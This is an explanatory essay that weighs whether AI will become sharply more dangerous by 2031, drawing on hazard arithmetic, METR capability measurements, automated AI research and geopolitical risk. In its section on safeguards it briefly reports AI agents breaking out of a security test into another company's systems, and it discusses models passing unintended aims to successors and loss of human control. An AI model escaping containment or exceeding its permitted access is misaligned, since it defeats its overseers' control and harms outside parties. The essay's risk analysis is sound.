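# Will AI and related technologies become sharply more dangerous within five years, given geopolitical and social conditions?

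## What the claim says and what would count as a sharp rise

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes software, helps with laboratory research and carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Many researchers, company heads and officials expect dangers from it as well as benefits. Some of them forecast that AI, together with the technologies it speeds up, such as biotechnology and hacking tools, will become sharply more dangerous between December 2026 and about 2031. Part of their reason is that large states are competing for advantage and trust is low in many societies, and they think both conditions make accidents and misuse more likely and harder to contain.

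Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. AI systems may pursue goals their makers never intended. Many separate choices may also add up to harm as AI spreads through an economy, for example if it puts large numbers of people out of work or gathers power in a few hands.

Five years may be too short a time to pass an AI law and apply it in full. The European Commission published its impact assessment for the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in June 2024. In August 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) still referred to full application as a future date. A law proposed in December 2026 that moved at the same speed would not apply in full until after the five years were over. The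 leading AI companies, by contrast, replace their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) at least once a year, so several generations will separate the models of 2031 from those of 2026.

### Four claims in one

The forecast bundles four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. AI and the technologies it speeds up become more capable of causing harm.
2. Harm, or the chance of it, grows as a result.
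3. Political and social conditions make that harm likelier or larger.
4. The rise is sharp, not a steady climb.

People often treat evidence of capability as evidence of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the two by tracing a path from a hazard through an event to its consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, which is also useful in medical research. The event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. If a new model answers more questions about viruses than the old one, that supports the claim about capability, but it doesn't show whether anyone with the intent, materials and laboratory skill will try to release a pathogen, or whether the police will notice them first.

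Grey and Segerie list several "risk amplifiers", including races between developers and failures of coordination, which they say make every kind of AI danger more likely and more severe. These amplifiers could matter even if AI stopped improving, since the same model can do more damage when two nuclear powers are close to war. They could also matter little, because a lone attacker can do harm without an arms race. Grey and Segerie draw curves in which danger climbs with capability, but they say the curves are illustrative, not forecasts. Someone could accept that AI will grow more capable, that harm will follow and that politics will make it worse, and still expect the danger to rise gradually.

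### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Risk is the chance of a harmful event in a stated period, combined with how severe the harm would be. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51 also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the guide as the root of many international standards on product risks. Danger can therefore rise because harmful events become more likely or more severe.

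*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for people writing the UN climate panel's reports, names three components of risk: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Climate scientists' standard example is flooding. For a town on a river, the hazard is how often and how high the river floods. Exposure is what the water could reach, such as houses on low ground. Vulnerability is how badly those houses and their occupants would fare in a flood, which depends on things like construction and early warning. Flood damage can fall even as floods become more frequent, if the town moves houses uphill or builds them better. Reisinger and colleagues therefore tell report writers not to describe flood risk as rising when they have assessed only the hazard.

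Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, add a fourth component of risk, response, which is what people do about the danger. Response usually lowers risk but can also raise it, as when farmers plant energy crops to limit warming and displace food crops. It can also come late for non-engineering reasons. Their Carbon Brief article, *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), describes how officials delayed effective measures when Cape Town was running out of water in 2018, partly because declaring a disaster carried a political risk.

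For AI, the hazard might be a model that finds security flaws in common software. Exposure would be the number of hospitals and banks that run the software. Vulnerability would be the share of them that have neither fixed the flaws nor kept backups. Response would be how quickly anyone detects an attack and restores service. The claim about capability concerns the hazard, and the claim about political and social conditions mostly concerns exposure, vulnerability and response, although rivalry can also push developers to build such models faster.

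In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) express AI risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. They warn that the multiplication signs only indicate that the components interact, so the equation should not be used to calculate a probability. Because of this interaction, modest changes in several components at once might produce a large change in overall risk. A town can recover from a flood, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people who had lost control of a very capable AI system might have no ability to cope.

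### Annual hazard and cumulative probability

Statisticians also use the word "hazard" for a rate. The annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The cumulative probability is the chance that it happens by a stated date.

Floods are another useful comparison. A "100-year flood" has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any single year, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. The chance of at least one in a century is about 63%, and they don't come at regular intervals. On the Danube at Passau, the gaps between such floods from 1501 to 2013 ranged from 37 to 192 years, according to Wikipedia's article *100-year flood*.

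The arithmetic is short. If the annual hazard is h, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative probability p is whatever remains:

p = 1 − (1 − h)^n

The same relation read backwards turns a forecast for a period into a yearly figure:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A catastrophe can be more likely over a longer period without any year being more dangerous than another. For example, if a hypothetical catastrophe has a constant 3% chance of happening each year, it has a 14% chance of happening within five years and a 26% chance within ten. A forecaster who gives 14% by the end of 2031 and 26% by the end of 2036 has therefore not predicted a rise in danger.

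One cumulative probability can't show how a danger changes over time, because converting it to an annual hazard gives only the constant rate that would have produced it. Showing a change takes cumulative probabilities for at least two dates. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives a 4% chance of the event by the end of 2028 and a 20% chance by the end of 2031. The annual hazard for the first two years is then about 2%. The chance of no event is 96% through 2028 and 80% through 2031, so the chance of getting through the last three years, if nothing happens in the first two, is 80/96, or 83%. That is an annual hazard of about 6%, so this forecaster expects the danger to roughly triple.

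Four hypothetical paths show that different futures can produce similar headline numbers. The last column applies if the hazard stays at its year-five level and the event has not yet happened.

| Path | Annual hazard, years 1 to 5 | Chance within five years | Chance in the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 14% | 14% |
| Slow rise | 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% | 14% | 18% |
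| Sharp rise | 1%, 1.8%, 3.2%, 5.6%, 10% | 20% | 41% |
| High and constant | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 41% | 41% |

A sharp rise is an annual hazard that ends the five years several times higher than it began, as in the path from 1% to 10%. The high, constant path is the most dangerous over the whole period, but it isn't a sharp rise because its annual hazard stays the same. The path from 1% to 10% has a five-year total of 20%. A constant annual hazard of 4.4% would give the same total, but the annual hazard in 2031 would be 4.4% instead of 10%.

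Quiet early years are weak evidence against a sharp rise. The chance of three years without the event is 94% on the sharp path and 91% on the constant 3% path, so calm years from 2027 to 2029 would, if anything, fit the sharp path slightly better.

Some researchers have built hazards of this shape into formal models, which usually measure hazard by the month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. It considers the risk of catastrophic failure or loss of human control during a "takeoff", a period of very fast growth in AI's abilities. It assumes a total probability of 75%, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also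 assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The modellers chose both inputs rather than observing them. Together they give a probability of about 29% before those months and, if nothing has gone wrong by then, about 65% during them.

Speed might also matter in these models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates state hazard, the danger of having an AI model of a given ability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with every month, and step hazard with every gain in ability. If developers improve their models twice as fast, they take twice as many steps each year, so the annual hazard rises even though no single step is more dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same split, points out that slower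 progress means more months at each level of ability, and so more state hazard, but also more time for safety research. No one has measured how far a year of safety research lowers the hazard, so we don't know how much the extra time would help.

### How the threshold for harm changes the question

These figures mean little without a definition of the event, and "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Their paper reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Chin's definition starts at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.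 Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that kill or otherwise affect about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people.

An attack on hospital computers that killed 50 people would be a national tragedy but would meet none of these definitions. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, it would count as "substantial". A software failure that closed banks for a week and cost more than $100 billion could be catastrophic on the same scale without killing anyone. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, far above a threshold of 1 million deaths but below a threshold of 10% of humanity.

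The threshold also determines what evidence is available and how much the probability can rise. Accidents and attacks that kill 50 people happen often enough for past records to help. The death of 10% of humanity has no modern precedent, so forecasters must rely on argument and models. If an AI-related event with 50 deaths already had a one-in-three chance each year, that chance could not rise tenfold, and the number of such events per year would be the better measure. An annual chance of 0.01% that 10% of humanity dies could rise tenfold and still be only 0.1%. Two people who agree on every underlying number can therefore disagree about whether AI is becoming "sharply more dangerous".

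Even a written scale leaves room for judgment. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes in their thresholds could have moved some dangers across the 10% line they used for comparison. They also caution that their types of harm may not be matched in severity, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The assessment also depends on which harms are attributed to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* includes events that AI makes worse as well as events it causes, so it covers many wars, frauds and epidemics that could have happened without AI.

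The AI Futures Project and many researchers at frontier AI companies think fast AI progress is enough on its own to make the danger rise steeply. Many scholars of international security and AI governance think rivalry between states and strain within societies are what make an otherwise manageable technology dangerous. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the danger to grow slowly because firms, governments and people take years to put a new technology to use.

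## The view that fast AI progress will make the next five years much more dangerous

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in January that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, he asked AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, 2026). His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

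More than twenty researchers described the same worry at length that month in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki also published his own warning, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

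Their case has four steps:

1. The abilities of AI models are growing exponentially.
2. Dangerous abilities come along with the general ones.
3. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
4. Safeguards improve more slowly than abilities do.

If all four hold, the annual hazard could be low today and several times higher before 2031. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that the rate at which progress accelerates "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

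### How fast abilities are growing

The best-known yardstick is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

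Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too low. That spring, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

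Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years they cover. According to Chan and colleagues, horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. The AI Futures Project, which published the April 2025 *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI automates AI research, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

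A working month is about 167 hours. To go from 16 hours to 167, the horizon must double log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 times. That takes about 14 months at a four-month doubling time and 24 months at a seven-month one. Counting from spring 2026, models would complete half of month-long tasks by mid-2027 or by spring 2028. Both dates fall well before 2031, so the difference between these doubling times may hardly matter for the five-year question. It matters more whether the trend continues and whether METR's tasks represent real work.

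The trend has become hard to read because the models are near the limit of what METR's original test suite can measure. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for some of these are guesses. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities still improved exponentially on the new suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

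Each doubling in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For the models, a 30-minute task was barely harder than a two-minute one, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's curve less impressive than it looks, but barely affects the significance of the growth since models passed the 30-minute mark, which is what worries Amodei and the others.

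*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount, as degrees Celsius do, so no chart can settle whether general ability grows exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust claims of exponential growth, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, which depends on whether models become able to do particular harmful things.

Progress may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have made large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The post argues that this training started from a small share of computing budgets, and that the rapid gains will end once that share is large.

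### Whether the test tasks stand for real work

METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much real work doesn't. In 2025 METR warned that models with fast-growing horizons could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon a model would need before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

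OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, that agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

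These rates imply a 50% horizon of about two hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview in the spring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses gaps like this to argue that test-based charts badly overstate what AI can do on messy work, and that the gap between the charts and actual performance is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies.

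Naam is probably right about how long the horizon is, but it is less clear that he is right about how fast it is growing. In the same OpenAI figures, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the horizon at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. The table repeats the earlier calculation with OpenAI's lower starting point and adds a task of one working year, about 2,000 hours.

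| Starting horizon | Task length | Doublings needed | Date at a 4-month doubling | Date at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's tests, spring 2026 | 1 month | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 16 hours, METR's tests, spring 2026 | 1 year | 7.0 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 hours, OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 1 month | 6.4 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2 hours, OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 1 year | 10.0 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |

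Even if the horizon starts at two hours, AI would be able to do month-long tasks before 2031 at either rate. If the horizon on real work doubles only once a year, that would happen in early 2033. All these dates assume that judgment improves along with coding, and METR's November update gives some reason to doubt that. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

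### From general skill to dangerous skill

The same AI skills can be used for good or harm. A model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to fix can also find it for an attacker. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both vaccines and viruses. Mother Jones quotes Cotra in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) as expecting that AI systems that had improved themselves through repeated rounds of research could "very quickly develop novel weapons".

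Low reliability is less of a barrier to using AI for attacks than for ordinary work such as accounting, where being right half the time isn't good enough. An attacker who can try a hundred times without being caught may need to succeed only once.

The skills don't all improve at the same rate, however. Training works best where a computer can check the answer within seconds, as in mathematics, programming and, to a large extent, hacking. Progress in biology may depend on laboratory results, which are slower and noisier. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could surpass people in hacking or mathematics long before it surpasses them generally, which would give society more time to respond. The danger could therefore rise much faster in some fields than in others.

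### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project and Chan and colleagues expect AI progress to accelerate as AI takes over AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development (R&D) that AI completed with only high-level human supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

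Such figures measure activity, and a company can write far more code without building better models any sooner. TechRadar makes this point about OpenAI's numbers in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). METR tried to measure the effect on AI progress instead, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important new evidence for this section's view. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

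METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year, as The Indian Express explains in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR ruled out the possibility that faster growth in training compute caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would mean AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

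Several things could make the estimate too high:

- METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would flatter whatever came next. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists this among METR's own caveats, along with the narrowness of the index.

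In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR called these estimates very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR relies on the company for access. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion told readers that the assessment "is missing too much", Mother Jones reports.

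Until recently, Anthropic's own documents supported an objection. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model in September, still did not claim a doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The later card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. All three numbers are within METR's margin of error, so they are better evidence that AI is speeding up research than that the speed-up grew during the autumn.

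If each gain in ability is as dangerous as the last, doubling the pace of progress doubles the year's step hazard, the danger that comes from training stronger models. Doubling is less than the several-fold rise that counts as sharp. For the rise to be sharp, progress would have to keep accelerating or later gains would have to be more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

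Chan and colleagues describe how fast AI progress might continue. Once AI can do research as well as an expert, a company can run many copies of it. They estimate that a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. These AI researchers would find better methods, which would yield more or better AI researchers, and so on.

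Good ideas also become harder to find as a field matures. Everything then depends on which effect is stronger, and a short model captures the contest. Let A be the quality of AI software. Let λ (lambda) measure how much more progress comes from more research labour, and β (beta) how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is

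growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. When λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. When it is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is above or below 1.

Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average values behind these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in which case the first nine would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

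The result is sensitive to its inputs. The 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which the loop dies out. At r = 0.73, with β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some gains that the estimates credit to better software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. Chan and colleagues say all this, and also give reasons why r might be higher, such as the omission of improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

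The 17 months begin only when AI has automated all AI research. For a tenfold acceleration to arrive by the end of 2031, full automation would have to come by about the middle of 2030. Even then other limits could slow the loop:

- **Computing power.** Researchers must test ideas in experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the available analysis suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion.
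- **Data.** The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, but this may not work elsewhere.
- **Time.** Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** Nobody has good data on which these are. METR's failed attempt to get useful tests from AI models suggests that choosing what to investigate may be among them.

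The loop wasn't sustaining itself in mid-2026. Chan and colleagues cite a July paper by Tom Cunningham and others, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, as evidence that productivity gains from AI had not reached the necessary threshold, though newer models were probably getting close. METR's November findings don't contradict this, because Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, and good assistants can produce an acceleration of 1.7 without a runaway process. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its staff had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

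### Why safeguards might fall behind

Fast progress would be less worrying if protection improved at the same speed. Chan and colleagues think this is possible in computing, where AI can write defences as quickly as attacks, but they doubt it is possible in biology. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it person by person. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but it can do little to speed up the injections.

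Fast progress also strains oversight inside the companies. As AI does more of the research, fewer people understand that research well enough to notice faults in it, and an AI system with aims its makers didn't intend could pass them on to its successor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite this as an early example of AI escaping containment. Governments respond even more slowly than companies, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello.

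Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. People who expect fast progress to make AI much more dangerous and people who expect no sharp rise in danger would both predict low risk today. The possibility that the warning came late better supports the first group, because companies plan to tighten their safeguards when such thresholds are crossed.

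Safety work is growing too. At OpenAI, the time researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, more in absolute terms than in any other major research area. AI could speed up this research as well. But hours worked don't measure how much protection the research provides, and nobody has a measure of safeguards comparable to METR's horizons. The claim that safeguards are falling behind rests on reasoning and a few incidents, which makes it the hardest of the four steps to test.

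### When the turning point might come

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. All the forecasters now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect that companies won't be able to make such systems safe in time, and they think China could probably steal the training recipe.

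They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
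| A simple model that assumes a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several draw on the same data from Anthropic and one assumes the explosion in advance. The new evidence also fit the full model poorly. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The forecasters concluded that their model had been wrong, but METR's uncertain measurement could instead have been too high, in which case much of the update would be a mistake.

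Others who share the fear are more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, however, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such dangers are more likely a few years away.

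A broader panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

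The definition requires an AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as a person, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could help to make a weapon or take over most AI research long before it met all those conditions, so the panel's 2050 date is not a forecast of when AI will become seriously dangerous.

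The definition explains only part of the gap. AI that automates all white-collar work is at least as demanding a standard, and the AI Futures forecasters give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The panel's 80% and 25% together imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's work at Anthropic, and its members may since have moved closer to the AI Futures Project. Their forecasts of test results were already cautious. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

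## The view that rivalry and social strain multiply the danger

Many scholars of security and governance think AI is becoming more dangerous because it is arriving during an arms race, while treaties lapse and trust falls. They doubt that AI's abilities are the main reason to worry about the next five years, since even a fairly modest model might cause a disaster under these conditions.

Suppose AI keeps improving at its present pace, but the United States, China and Russia resume arms control talks and public trust recovers. People who think fast progress is enough on its own, such as Amodei and the AI Futures Project, would still expect the danger to rise steeply. Those who blame the combination of fast progress, rivalry and social strain would expect a much smaller rise. Both groups could be partly right, since rivalry is one reason AI is progressing so fast.

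### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) mainly blames political leaders. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists founded the magazine in 1945, and in 1947 it created the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

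The board argues that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries have become more aggressive and nationalistic, which undermines the cooperation that could reduce the risks of nuclear war, climate change, misused biotechnology and AI. It calls the trend towards autocracy a "threat accelerant" rather than an existential threat in itself, and thinks autocracy makes leaders less accountable and other threats harder to reverse.

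In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board describes AI as a danger in itself, especially if armed forces rely on it when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make that decision, but that AI could conceivably help prepare it. The board also expects AI-made falsehoods to hinder governments' responses to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

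The board sets the clock by judgement each year, after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. It gives no formula, so 85 seconds corresponds to no particular chance of catastrophe, and a move of four seconds doesn't mean the danger grew by 4 or 5%. The setting also combines nuclear weapons, climate, biology and AI, so nobody can work out AI's share of it. The clock is evidence that a well-informed group thinks the world became more dangerous during 2025, but it isn't a forecast for 2031. The board says leaders could still turn the clock back, for example by resuming talks on nuclear arms.

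### Three factors and their product

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the argument more structure. The Federation, an American think tank, drew on workshops that more than 300 people attended. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the work. The Federation starts from a formula that is common in US national security:

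risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means how much harm follows. The Federation thinks AI may increase all three at once, because it helps attackers, makes important systems more complicated and leaves less time to react when something fails.

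If each of the three factors rises by half over five years, or about 8% a year, their product rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 times its old value. The danger could therefore more than triple without a dramatic change in any single factor. If one factor falls by half while the other two rise by half, the product rises to only 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.1 times its old value. A 56% cut in one factor would cancel the growth in the other two.

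To illustrate these multiples, suppose attackers make two serious attempts a year on a country's water supply, each with a 1% chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| All three rise by half | 3 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 68 | 4.4% |
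| Better defences halve the chance of success | 3 | 0.5% | 1,500 | 23 | 1.5% |

When all three factors rise by half, expected deaths are multiplied by 3.4 but the chance of a successful attack by only 2.2, because one factor, deaths per attack, affects how deadly attacks are but not how often they succeed. The 3.4 figure therefore overstates how close this example comes to a sharp rise in the annual hazard. The gap between the two figures would be smaller if we counted only attacks above some number of deaths, because deadlier attacks would exceed that number more often.

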